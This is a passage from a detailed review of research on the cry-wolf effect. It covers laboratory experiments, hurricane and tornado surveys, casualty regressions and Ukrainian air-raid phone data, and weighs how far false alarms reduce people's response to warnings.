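For the first nine seasons, the computer gave one group accurate forecasts and another group forecasts that often exaggerated the risk. False alarms made up about 25% of the first group's warnings and 58% of the second group's. Misses were about equally common in both groups. Everyone then got an accurate forecast for the tenth season.

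When the last forecast carried a warning, people who had received accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and those who had received more false alarms offered 305. This cry-wolf effect was 0.2 standard deviations, or about 8% of the offer. Participants still offered more when the stated probability was higher, and that probability affected their offers more than the history of false alarms did.

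Participants also reacted much less than their own experience could have justified. Warnings had been right about 75% of the time in the accurate group and 42% of the time in the group with exaggerated forecasts. Risk-neutral participants who ignored the stated probability and went only by that record would have offered about 373 and 211 points, a difference of 162. The actual difference was 25. Nine seasons are too few to justify discarding a forecast entirely, so some of this restraint was reasonable. Even so, the result does not suggest that people overreact to false alarms when they are given a probability.

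The experiment separates the effects of false alarms and misses better than the road-salting task does, but it doesn't separate the effect of false alarms from that of more frequent warnings. People with exaggerated forecasts received warnings in about 83% of seasons, compared with 51% in the accurate group. Some of the fall in their offers could therefore be due to warning fatigue.

False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as false alarms in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that lost trust in a warning does not come back. But the same result could occur even if trust can recover. In the updating example from the previous section, a false alarm counts the same whenever it occurs, and later hits can still raise the estimate. Improving the forecasts partway through would test recovery better. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues report that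 Joslyn and LeClerc did this in 2012 and found that people who had seen large errors early remained distrustful, though that study did not separate false alarms from misses.

### False alarms compared with misses

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave a third group forecasts that often understated the risk, so that almost half of all seasons brought an extreme event without a warning. In the tenth season, this group offered 202 points when there was no warning, compared with 170 in the group that received accurate forecasts. This increase in caution was 0.23 standard deviations, about as large as the decrease from false alarms.

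People who had experienced many misses offered more after a warning than the accurate group did (349 points against 330), even though misses, like false alarms, show that a forecaster is unreliable. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that these people had learned that forecasts understated the risk and adjusted every forecast upwards. The same people also paid less attention to the stated probability after a warning, which could lead them to overspend on small risks.

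Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) studied false alarms and misses by automated systems. Song and Wolfe cite their work, along with Breznitz's, for the finding that operators tend to ignore a system with too many false alarms and may respond worse to critical events. But ignoring an unreliable system can have a benefit. Song and Wolfe describe a driving-simulator study in which drivers whose collision alarm gave false alarms kept watching the road, and coped better when it missed a real danger than drivers who were used to a perfect alarm.

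Whether misses or false alarms do more harm depends on what people do when there is no alarm. A miss does little harm if the operator checks the instruments anyway, but it may be disastrous if the operator assumes that silence means safety. Similarly, if false alarms lead a driver to ignore a warning beep, this does little harm when the driver can see the hazard.

### Drivers who did not use the warning

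Song and Wolfe's own experiments show how hard it can be to interpret a lack of response. In the first, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos and indicated as quickly as possible whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every video contained a hazard, and a beep signaled the hazard in 80% of them. The beeps helped even when they came slightly late, and those that came half a second early sped up responses by roughly 400 milliseconds.

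The second experiment added false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched videos, only half of which contained a hazard. For one group, 20 of 100 beeps were false alarms, and for the other, 50 were, so a beep carried no information. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. The statistical evidence favoured no benefit over a benefit by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

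Song and Wolfe infer that drivers ignored the beeps because of the false alarms. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, whatever the false alarm ratio, and that 20 was too many. Several earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at different ratios, but those studies included eight or fewer false alarms.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. If false alarms reduce the use of warnings, participants who heard 20 false alarms might be expected to use the beeps more than those who heard 50, but they did not. Hazards were also half as common as in the first experiment, so false alarms were not the only change. Because participants already located hazards correctly about 93% of the time, warnings could help only a little. In videos without a hazard, a false beep made people respond faster, which suggests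 that they were not ignoring the sound completely.

### Small stakes and frequent events

Random assignment gives laboratory experiments a major advantage over surveys. A county with many false tornado warnings may differ from other counties in income, housing or experience of storms, and any of these could affect how residents respond. In the salting and protection experiments, the groups differed only in the forecasts and advice they received. The results are therefore good evidence that inaccurate warnings can make people comply less, at least when feedback is prompt and clear.

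Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such feedback, and they cannot lose trust over a false alarm they never learn about. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be weaker in ordinary life than in these experiments.

The stakes also differ from those of a real emergency. A student in the salting task could earn $3 for matching the result of following the program's advice, plus $1 for each further $5,000 of imaginary money. Participants in the protection experiment could win or lose £5. People who might lose a child have far more reason to respond to a doubtful warning, but they also have far more reason to resent a false alarm if responding means closing a business or driving all night. We can't tell from the experiments which of these matters more. Breznitz's shocks could frighten people, but nobody had to choose between danger and a costly evacuation.

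Dangers are also common in the laboratory experiments. Roads froze on 30% of nights, half of all seasons were extreme, and half of the videos in Song and Wolfe's second experiment contained a hazard. By contrast, most people who receive tornado warnings have never been hit by a tornado. LeClerc cites research showing that people judge unlikely events to be less likely when they learn about them from experience than when they read the probability, perhaps especially after repeated false alarms. Long runs without a real event could therefore weaken responses more than any of these experiments suggest. However, people outside the laboratory might take years to hear the 20 false alarms that Song and Wolfe's participants heard in one session.

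Unlike the residents of Carnation, who could check their phones, participants in the salting and protection experiments had no other source of information, so they could act on any doubts only by taking less protective action. In other alarm experiments cited by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, participants could look for further information, and those who had experienced more misses did so more often when no alarm sounded. People who distrust a siren may likewise check before they leave. Checking takes little of the available time if a hurricane is two days away, but it could take most of it if a dam has failed upstream.

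## Surveys of people warned of hurricanes and tornadoes

After a real storm, researchers can ask people whose homes and families were at risk what they did and why. This makes surveys better evidence than experiments of how people behave in real danger. Surveys are weaker evidence of what causes that behaviour, because researchers did not control how many false alarms those people had heard.

### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

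In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast as Hurricane Bertha and later Hurricane Fran approached, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow, a geographer at the University of South Carolina, and her co-author Susan Cutter used the two evacuations to look for a cry-wolf effect. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores.

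Dow (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, an online talk about the survey, reported that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had done the same thing both times. If these percentages all describe the same people, they are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Left for Fran | Stayed for Fran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 39% | 3% | 42% |
| Stayed for Bertha | 21% | 37% | 58% |
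| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Only 3% of the sample, or about eight people, behaved like the villagers in the fable by answering the first alarm and ignoring the second. Seven times as many did the reverse. (The figures are approximate, because the team accepted anyone who had been in the area for at least one of the two storms.)

But Fran was the stronger storm, so people had good reason to leave whatever they thought of the last warning. Suppose 75% would have left for Fran if Bertha had never threatened them. The false alarm would then have kept 15% of residents at home, even though evacuation rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran. To rule out such an effect, Dow and Cutter would have needed a similar town that faced Fran but had not evacuated for Bertha.

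Also, 76% of the people surveyed had dealt with a hurricane threat before Bertha. As in the updating example, one more false alarm should make little difference to someone with a long record to judge from. Earlier false alarms may already have made people less likely to evacuate by 1996. Dow cited previous studies in which 90–95% of people in high-risk areas evacuated for hurricanes, far more than in her survey. But she surveyed shoppers at a supermarket, who may have included people from lower-risk areas, where 25–35% is typical.

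The reasons people gave are better evidence against a large cry-wolf effect than the evacuation rates. When interviewers asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane, 21% said no. A few of them complained that recent storms had missed or that leaders had "cried wolf too often", but the largest group thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had not left for Bertha or Fran either, so only about 4% of the sample had evacuated at least once that year and now said they would stay. Another 48% said their decision would depend on things like the storm's strength and path, and fewer than 2% of that group mentioned orders from the governor or local officials.

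Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role in people's decisions, but that officials had lost a great deal of credibility. Some 6–8% of respondents named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel, a cable television station. This is weak evidence of a loss, because the team had no survey from before Bertha and officials may have ranked low all along. Those who evacuated for the two storms still ranked the governor's order about level with media reports among their reasons for leaving, so people can comply with an order while looking elsewhere for information they trust.

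Evidence from later hurricanes is similar but less systematic. After Florida had four hurricanes in 2004, researchers asked people there why they had not evacuated. The two main reasons were that they did not expect the storm to hit their area and that they thought their house would be safe if it did, according to the magazine *Governing*. In 2019, Hurricane Dorian threatened South Carolina for days, and in some evacuation zones more people stayed than left (Morgan, 2019, *Complacency Isn't the Only Reason People Don't Evacuate for Hurricanes*). Low turnout alone is not enough to show evacuation fatigue, though it is often discussed that way, because people may also have stayed after looking at the forecast and judging the storm too weak or too far away, or because they could not afford to go.

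### What people learn from a near miss

Bertha and Fran were near misses as well as false alarms, since both struck the next state up the coast. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin gave people hypothetical choices about buying flood insurance and evacuating. People who learned that earlier storms had done no harm, although only by luck, were less willing to buy insurance or evacuate than people without that information. They seemed to treat good luck as a sign that they were safe.

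In a follow-up published in 2012, the same three researchers found that people took more precautions if they saw the near miss as a disaster that had almost happened. For example, if a flood stopped at the end of a street, one resident might conclude that the street doesn't flood, while a neighbour who had seen the water reach the last house might conclude that hers could be next. Both heard the same warning and neither suffered any damage, but the first would be less likely to leave next time and the second more likely.

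Neither neighbour has changed her mind about the forecasters. The one who stays may fully believe the next warning but think her house can withstand the storm. That was the most common reason for refusing to leave in South Carolina and one of the two main reasons in Florida. A researcher who counted her as a case of the cry-wolf effect would be mistaking her confidence in the house for distrust of the warning. Better forecasts would not correct her view of the house, but a photograph of the water at her neighbour's door might.

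These choices were hypothetical, so they tell us more about how people reason about near misses than about how many would stay in a real storm. They may also explain why researchers who ask only whether someone has "experience" of a hazard get inconsistent results, since two people who have been through the same number of storms can have learned opposite lessons.

### What people mean by a false alarm

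Surveys about tornado warnings face an additional problem, which is that people disagree about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition in telephone interviews with 804 people and sorted the answers into six groups:

| Definition of a false alarm | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good cause | 35.2% |
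| No meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A malfunction or test of the warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened (no further explanation) | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The Weather Service's definition of a false alarm doesn't mention fault, but about three-quarters of the people interviewed brought up, unprompted, whether the warning had been justified. Some blamed honest mistakes, such as a spotter who thought he saw a funnel, and one said "they lied to us". A few considered every tornado warning justified, so they did not believe in false alarms at all.

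Someone who counts only unjustified warnings as false alarms will find fewer in the official record than someone who counts every warning without a tornado. Others use a wider definition than the Weather Service does. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites interviews in three southern states in which residents also counted tornado watches as false alarms if they saw no clear sign of a tornado. A watch means only that conditions favour tornadoes, so it can be correct even if none forms.

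How people define a false alarm may also affect how many they think they have had. In Trainor and colleagues' simple correlations, people who defined false alarms as unjustified warnings reported more of them. The regression, which adjusts for other characteristics, seemed to show the opposite, which Trainor and colleagues found hard to interpret. The coding may explain the discrepancy. The regression table lists results for men, white people and households without children, all coded zero. If the line for "unjustified" also describes people coded zero, meaning those who did *not* give that definition, the two analyses agree.

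Most people thought false alarms were rare, however they defined the term. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10, 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the counties had official false alarm ratios above 50%. Interviewers called within weeks of a notable storm, usually one that had produced a tornado, which may have made people less likely to recall earlier false alarms.

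### The official ratio and what people did

Trainor and colleagues wanted to measure what people did rather than what they intended to do, before memories faded. From 2008 to 2010, they watched for significant storms, picked a county where forecasters had issued a tornado warning or a tornado had struck, and called landline numbers there for about two weeks. They did this for 17 events in 11 states. Because they worked quickly, they tried each number no more than four times, and the response rate was only 11%. Of the respondents, 66% were women and 31% were over 65, compared with 51% and 13% of the counties' residents.

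Interviewers asked whether people had taken any protective action in response to the event. Trainor and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the county's official false alarm ratio over about three years, along with age, sex, race, children, trust in local weather forecasters, experience of tornadoes and other factors. Each additional percentage point in the ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of acting (a coefficient of −0.020, with *p* = 0.003).

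A false alarm ratio ten points higher went with 18% lower odds of acting. If 60% of people acted in a county with a ratio of 70%, about 55% would be expected to act in a similar county with a ratio of 80%. The same ten-point difference went with an even larger drop, 39%, in the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. But other differences between households mattered at least as much. Having no family emergency plan went with as large a drop in the odds of acting as a ratio 39 points higher.

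Even if false alarms caused the whole relationship, reducing them would not necessarily protect more people. The three-point fall in the Weather Service's false alarm ratio between 2011 and 2015 should have increased the odds of acting by about 6%, raising compliance from 60% to 61%. But detection fell from 75% to 58% over the same years, so the share of tornadoes for which a resident both received a warning and acted on it would have fallen from 45% to about 36%. This comparison exaggerates the harm, since 2011 was an unusually good year and most of the lost detections were of weak tornadoes. Still, such a small gain in compliance cannot make up for a large loss of detection.

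False alarms may not have caused the relationship. The 804 people surveyed came from only 17 counties, so the false alarm ratio took at most 17 different values, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result. The regression's measures of fit also imply that it included only about 370 of those people, presumably because the others left at least one question unanswered.

The event people described could also have affected their county's ratio, which covered a period that included the year of the event. Suppose a county had three warnings in three years, and the two that were not in the survey were false. Its ratio would be 67% if the surveyed warning was followed by a tornado and 100% if it was not. People are also more likely to take shelter when they can see or hear a tornado. Low ratios would then be associated with high rates of sheltering even if nobody remembered any false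 alarms. The regression included the number of tornadoes in each county, but not the strength of the tornado in question or whether there was one. In Tulsa and Denver the event was a false alarm, and in the Bronx a tornado came without a warning, so people there had no warning to ignore.

Trainor and colleagues called their result the first direct evidence linking false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it. They also found that the official ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, after controlling for other factors. People who thought false alarms were frequent were no less likely to act. If false alarms do reduce response, it is unclear how they do so without people noticing them.

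### From errors to distrust to inaction

The obvious route would be through trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, looked for it in a large regional survey, which they matched with Weather Service records of warnings and tornadoes. Ripberger and colleagues (2013) had already presented an early version using an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. They describe a chain with three links:

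1. People who have experienced more errors tend to think the warning system less accurate, though knowledge and demographic characteristics also influence their opinion.
2. People who think the system inaccurate trust the Weather Service less.
3. People who trust the Weather Service less are less likely to choose protective action when given a hypothetical warning.

"Errors" here include both misses and false alarms, and both contributed to distrust. Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so it could lower trust as easily as raise it. People also tend to remember a tornado that struck without warning much better than a false alarm.

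Studies of other hazards support the link between trust and protective action. According to *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a review of many such studies, people who think the issuers of flash-flood warnings are competent are more willing to protect themselves. But most of this evidence is about intentions. People can say they would obey a hypothetical warning without having to do anything, and they can't look out of the window first, as they could with a real one.

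The total effect of a chain like this can be small even when every link is real. If a difference of one standard deviation at each step shifted the next by 0.3, three steps would produce a shift of only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Trainor and colleagues' correlations allow a rough check. The correlation was 0.075 between the official ratio and perceived false alarms, −0.168 between perceived false alarms and trust, and −0.057 between trust and doing nothing. Their product is less than 0.001. The direct correlation between the official ratio and doing nothing was 0.171, more than 200 times as large.

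The check is crude, and Trainor and colleagues asked about trust in local weather forecasters, while Ripberger and colleagues asked about the Weather Service. Even so, distrust can hardly have been the main reason people in those 17 counties did less where the ratio was higher. Ripberger and colleagues may be right that errors reduce trust and that trust affects intentions, even if this doesn't explain what Trainor and colleagues observed.

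### The southeastern surveys

Most US tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because many people there live in mobile homes. In the summer of 2016, Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys in 12 southeastern states, with 4,162 participants in all. Two were for residents of mobile homes, whom earlier researchers had largely neglected. A commercial survey company recruited the participants to fill demographic quotas.

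On average, participants rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the official false alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 88%. The two numbers were essentially unrelated, with correlations of 0.013 in one pair of surveys and 0.009 in the other. Lim and colleagues and Trainor and colleagues agree on this point.

The surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act. Lim and colleagues asked people who had received a tornado alert whether they had taken physical action in response, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. People in counties with a higher official false alarm ratio were no less likely to report doing so. The number of warnings in the county over five years made no significant difference either, which is evidence against warning fatigue as well as a cry-wolf effect. Mobile home residents were about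 as likely to act as everyone else.

The oddest result is that people who thought false alarms were more frequent were *more* likely to have acted. Their odds of having acted were about 0.8% higher for each point on the 100-point scale. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, by about twice as much. Both results can be true because participants did not treat frequent false alarms and accuracy as opposites, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

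One likely reason is that the question asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. People who follow every alert on their phones notice many false alarms and also tend to go to the basement, while people who ignore alerts don't remember which ones were false. Attention to the weather could therefore make people both report more false alarms and take more action, without either causing the other. Some people also give high ratings to almost anything in a survey, which would raise the reported frequency of false alarms and perhaps the number of people who say they acted.

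Lim and colleagues also asked people how false alarms affect them. About 58% agreed that after a false alarm they were more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% agreed that they were more likely to second-guess them. 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. People tend to describe themselves favourably in answers like these, so the percentages are weak evidence about behaviour. This tendency is a less likely explanation for their answers about emotions. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

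This counts against the idea that people generally resent false tornado alarms. Those alarms mostly send people to a safe room for a short time, while a false hurricane alarm can take up several days and leave people with a hotel bill and hours in traffic. During the evacuation for Hurricane Bertha, cars backed up on the only route off Hilton Head, and some residents who waited for the road to clear never left.

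Lim and colleagues conclude from their results that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it. This advice is reasonable if the cry-wolf effect is close to zero, but less so if Trainor and colleagues' estimate is right.

### Why the results conflict

The coefficients in the two papers look less comparable than they are. Trainor and colleagues measured the false alarm ratio in percentage points, and Lim and colleagues measured it from 0 to 1. On a common scale, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, the results are:

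| Survey | People in the regression (implied) | Change in the odds of acting if the ratio is ten points higher | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 counties, 2008–2010 | about 370 | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Southeast, surveys 1 and 2, 2016 | about 1,330 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Southeast, surveys 3 and 4, 2016 | about 1,190 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

Lim and colleagues' result is evidence against a drop as large as 18%, which both of their intervals exclude. A drop of 6%, the smallest in Trainor and colleagues' interval, is at the very edge of one of them. So either the effect differs between the two settings or at least one of the estimates is off. The intervals should probably be wider, because people in the same county share the same ratio and are not fully separate observations. This matters most for the survey with 17 counties.

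Official false alarm ratios in the Southeast may have been too high for differences between counties to have much effect. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the past five years had been false. Residents may hardly notice whether 85% or 100% of warnings are false, though they might notice the difference between 50% and 80%. LeClerc and Joslyn's salting experiment had a similar limitation, since more than half of the advice was false in every group.

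A county's ratio is also a poor measure of what its residents experienced. The average participant's county had about 13 warnings in five years, and many had fewer. In a county with five warnings, all five would be false 24% of the time even if forecasters there were right as often as the national average. A warning also usually covers only part of a county, so a resident may have heard only two of the five. Random error like this tends to hide a real relationship, which could help explain why Lim and colleagues found none. But Trainor and colleagues had the same problem, and they used a shorter period with presumably fewer warnings per county, so their strong result is more surprising.

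Both teams relied on people's memory of what they had done. Trainor and colleagues called within weeks of a particular storm, while the southeastern participants could have been recalling an event from long before. People who forget the details may report what they think they should have done, which would weaken any link with past false alarms. Landline surveys also reached an older group, while online panels attract people used to answering questions on a screen. Between 2008 and 2016, warnings began to arrive on mobile phones, which made it easier to check whether a storm was really coming.

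Lim and colleagues cite smaller studies with mixed results. Jauernic and Van den Broeke (2017) surveyed undergraduates in Nebraska and found that those who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of the southeastern result. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found that the relationship between experience of false alarms and whether people expected to shelter at once was too weak to distinguish from chance.

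### How a ratio could matter without being noticed

If Trainor and colleagues' result is real, people respond to a false alarm ratio that they cannot report. The difference between frequency and ratio may explain part of this puzzle. Suppose one county has two warnings in three years, both false, and another has 20, of which 14 are false. The first county has the higher ratio (100% against 70%), but residents asked how *frequent* false alarms are should give the second county the higher rating, because it had seven times as many. Their answers could be accurate and still bear no relation to the official ratio.

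People might also learn from false alarms without counting them. Someone who has gone to the basement several times for nothing may be slower to go again, even if they can't tell an interviewer how many of the warnings were false. The false alarm ratio might instead affect people through those around them. Local broadcasters who have seen many warnings fail may sound less urgent, and a neighbour who would once have phoned may not bother. These explanations are compatible with Trainor and colleagues' data, but none of these surveys tested them.

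The ratio may also reflect something else about a place. Forecasters may do worse where tornadoes are weak and brief, as many are in the Southeast, and residents there may have learned that most tornadoes do little harm, in which case they would be responding to the weather rather than to the forecasters' record. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over several years and compare what they do after a false alarm with what they do after a correct warning. Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both call for studies over time, since each questioned people only once.

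### Is the public complacent?

Much of the worry about false alarms assumes that people who do not take shelter have become complacent. As Lim and colleagues use the term, complacent people believe that a threat will not happen, so they ignore it and are unwilling to prepare. Morss, Ash and colleagues object that weather professionals commonly blame complacency when people fail to shelter, although few researchers have checked whether those people ignored the threat. They interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in person, asking how the survivors had judged their risk as the storm approached and how their vulnerability had affected what they did.

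People may fail to shelter because they have nowhere safe to go, are at work, or are spending the available minutes finding out where the storm is. About 7% of people in Dow and Cutter's survey had stayed through a hurricane because their jobs required it. Trainor and colleagues treated looking for information and protecting property as responses separate from sheltering, but a survey that measures only sheltering can't distinguish people who watched the radar throughout the warning from people who slept through it.

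Lim and colleagues gave people who had not acted a list of reasons and let them choose as many as applied. The most common reason, chosen 1,341 times, was that they did not believe the storm was a threat. For 868, a previous experience suggested they were not in danger, and 459 did not believe the alert was accurate. Only 202 said they did not care, regardless of the alert's accuracy or the threat.

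The last answer is the closest to complacency in the everyday sense, and the one about accuracy is the closest to the cry-wolf effect. Both were much less common than the belief that this particular storm was harmless. That belief is hard to classify, because someone who saw on the radar that the storm would pass ten miles to the north would tick the same box as someone who assumed that storms always pass to the north, though only the first had assessed the threat sensibly. The answer about previous experience is just as ambiguous, since it could refer to false alarms, near misses or a tornado that the person's house had withstood.

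Only survivors can answer surveys, so even with better questions, researchers could not learn from them whether false alarms led some people to ignore the warnings before the tornadoes that killed them. Simmons and Sutter used counts of deaths and injuries instead in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*.

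## Casualty records and phone-location data

Casualty records and phone-location data don't depend on what people say they did, which can reflect faulty memory or what they wish they had done. Casualty records include people whom interviewers can never reach, and phone data show where people went when an alarm sounded. But casualty records don't show what the victims did before the storm hit, and phone data don't show why people moved or stayed.

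### False alarms and tornado deaths

Economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* in 2009. Using data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they tested whether a tornado causes more casualties in an area with a high recent false alarm ratio than an otherwise similar tornado does elsewhere. Their results were consistent across several definitions of the area and the period, which matters because nobody knows how far away or how long ago a false alarm can be and still affect people.

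Their regression controlled for the tornado's strength, strike area, location and timing, according to *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, Ugarov's (2023) cost-benefit analysis of tornado warnings. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) describes a similar regression on tornadoes from the same years. Sutter and Simmons combined the national tornado archive with the Weather Service's warning records and census data, and also controlled for the share of mobile homes and how early each warning came.

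An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on how Simmons and Sutter defined the ratio. These differences are large compared with those for mobile homes, where the same increase in a county's share was associated with 36% more deaths and 26% more injuries in the 2010 regression.

The estimate for deaths depends on a small number of storms. Of almost 21,000 tornadoes in the 2010 data, only 347 killed anyone, and 41 of them caused half of all the deaths. A few dozen towns that happened to have high or low false alarm ratios could therefore change the result substantially. The estimate for injuries is more reliable because 1,988 tornadoes injured someone.

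Simmons and Sutter also estimated that the national fall in the false alarm ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%. Lead time affected casualties about as much as false alarms did. They inferred that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for better detection, or by doing the reverse.

### A second set of tornadoes

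Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found the same association while estimating what better radars would be worth. They modelled the expected number of deaths and injuries from a tornado, *μ*, as

ln *μ* = *α* ln *P* + *β* ln *S* + *γM* + *δF* + *εW* + *k*.

Here *P* is the number of people in the tornado's path, *S* the storm's energy per unit of area, *M* the share of those people in mobile homes and *F* the false alarm ratio along the path. *W* is 1 if the tornado had a warning and 0 if it did not, and *k* is a constant. The cry-wolf effect, if there is one, should make *δ* positive. Cho and Kurdzo estimated it at 0.579 for 1998–2017 and 0.622 for the period since October 2007, when the Weather Service began to draw warnings around storms instead of whole counties. Converted into percentages, with confidence intervals calculated from the published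 standard errors, the results are:

| Tornadoes | Change in casualties if the false alarm ratio is ten points higher | 95% confidence interval | Change in casualties if the tornado had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2017 | +6% | +3% to +9% | −55% |
| October 2007–2017 | +6% | +2% to +11% | −43% |

The tornadoes in the second row all happened after Simmons and Sutter's data end, so they test the association on new data. The effect may be smaller in these data. Cho and Kurdzo's estimate would match even the low end of the earlier range for deaths, 12%, only if one standard deviation were about 20 percentage points.

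Their coefficients can also be used to estimate roughly how a higher warning threshold would affect casualties. If forecasters detect 70% of tornadoes, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point would reduce casualties by about 0.6%. But in Brooks and Correia's model, this would also lower the detection rate by two points, which would increase casualties by 1.2% to 1.8%, or somewhat less if the missed tornadoes are mostly weak.

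One weakness of Cho and Kurdzo's model is that they calculated a single map of false alarm ratios for each long period. The ratio for a family struck in 2008 therefore includes false alarms from 2015, and it describes the place better than it describes the family's experience before they were struck. They also left out the season and the time of day, which earlier researchers had found to matter, because their cost model did not require them.

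### Dangerous places or distrustful residents

A place with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons. In Cho and Kurdzo's data, the false alarm ratio rises from about 67% close to a radar to about 76% some 200 km away (the distance is calculated from their figures), and people far from a radar may also live further from a hospital or in weaker houses. Where few people live, a brief tornado can also pass unseen, so the Weather Service records a correct warning as a false alarm. Controls for population and mobile homes remove only part of this problem.

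Sutter and Simmons's 2010 results show how misleading such a regression can be. Tornadoes with a warning of up to 15 minutes killed fewer people than similar tornadoes with no warning, but those with 16 to 20 minutes of warning killed 57% more. The longer warnings are unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. Forecasters can probably see the most dangerous storms coming sooner, and the damage scale used as a control may not capture all of the extra danger. An unmeasured difference between places could similarly produce the apparent effect of false alarms, which is smaller. The injury results are more plausible, since warnings were associated with fewer injuries at every lead time.

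Researchers could test the cry-wolf explanation with existing records. If false alarms harm people by making them ignore warnings, a high false-alarm ratio should increase casualties mainly in tornadoes that had a warning. Weak houses and distant hospitals would increase casualties in all tornadoes. Cho and Kurdzo's equation can't distinguish these cases because *F* and *W* enter it separately, so the ratio must have the same percentage effect with or without a warning.

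We can also check the casualty estimates by calculating how much behaviour would have to change to produce them. Ugarov assumes that 60% of people in permanent homes in a tornado's path protect themselves, and calculates that this reduces their risk by about 65%. On these figures, the 60% would have to fall to 48% to cause 12% more deaths, and to 32% to cause 29% more. The second drop is hard to believe for a difference of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio. Cho and Kurdzo's 6% requires a much smaller drop, to about 54%. Trainor and colleagues' telephone survey implies a similar drop, from 60% to 55%, when the false-alarm ratio is ten points higher.

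The two methods are very different, so their agreement is some evidence that the effect is real and modest. But the agreement could also be a coincidence, because the 60% figure is only an assumption, and Lim and colleagues found no fall in protective action.

False alarms may also lead people to delay taking shelter more than to forgo it. Ugarov cites studies in which only about 30% of people in warned counties responded, compared with 70% to 90% of those directly in a tornado's path. A household survey of survivors of the 2011 tornado outbreak in Alabama found that most had followed the media and that many took shelter only when the tornado was a minute or two away. If false alarms mainly make people wait for confirmation, their effect could appear larger in a survey about responses to warnings than in casualty records.

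James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, told the Christian Science Monitor he had no doubt that a high false alarm ratio killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings there were false, compared with 73% nationally. That difference would have meant about 4% more casualties, by Cho and Kurdzo's estimate. Spann could be right that some people died because of false alarms, but such a small increase is impossible to detect in one city's death toll.

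### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The most detailed records of behaviour under real danger come from the war in Ukraine. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied 3,256 air-raid alerts issued between March 15 and the end of September 2022. Ukrainians received the alerts through sirens, the messaging service Telegram and Air Alert, an app that two Ukrainian companies developed with government support. A data company supplied anonymous location records for about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of the mobile devices in the country.

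For every alert, Van Dijcke and colleagues measured how far phones in the region moved each minute from 10 minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after. Civilians could not know exactly when the next alert would come, so their movement just before it shows how much they would have moved without it. Movement stayed level until the alert and then rose sharply, which is strong evidence that the alerts made people move.

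The response was strongest from March to June and much weaker from July to September. It fell less in the countryside than in cities. The minute-by-minute comparison can't explain this decline, because much else about the war changed between March and September. Van Dijcke and colleagues therefore tested three explanations: people had found other ways to shelter, had learned that alerts were unreliable, or had grown tired of them.

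A switch from running to a shelter to using their own cellars doesn't explain why people moved less after later alerts. Phones also record altitude, which would still have dropped if people were going down to their cellars. It did drop after alerts in March and April, but by the last period the drop had shrunk to about zero.

People could also have stayed indoors and followed the "rule of two walls", the advice to put at least two walls between oneself and the street. To check this, Van Dijcke and colleagues looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home and at phones that kept moving. The response declined just as much in both groups. This is weaker evidence than the altitude data, because a person away from home can shelter in an office corridor, and the sample of moving phones leaves out anyone who stopped to take cover.

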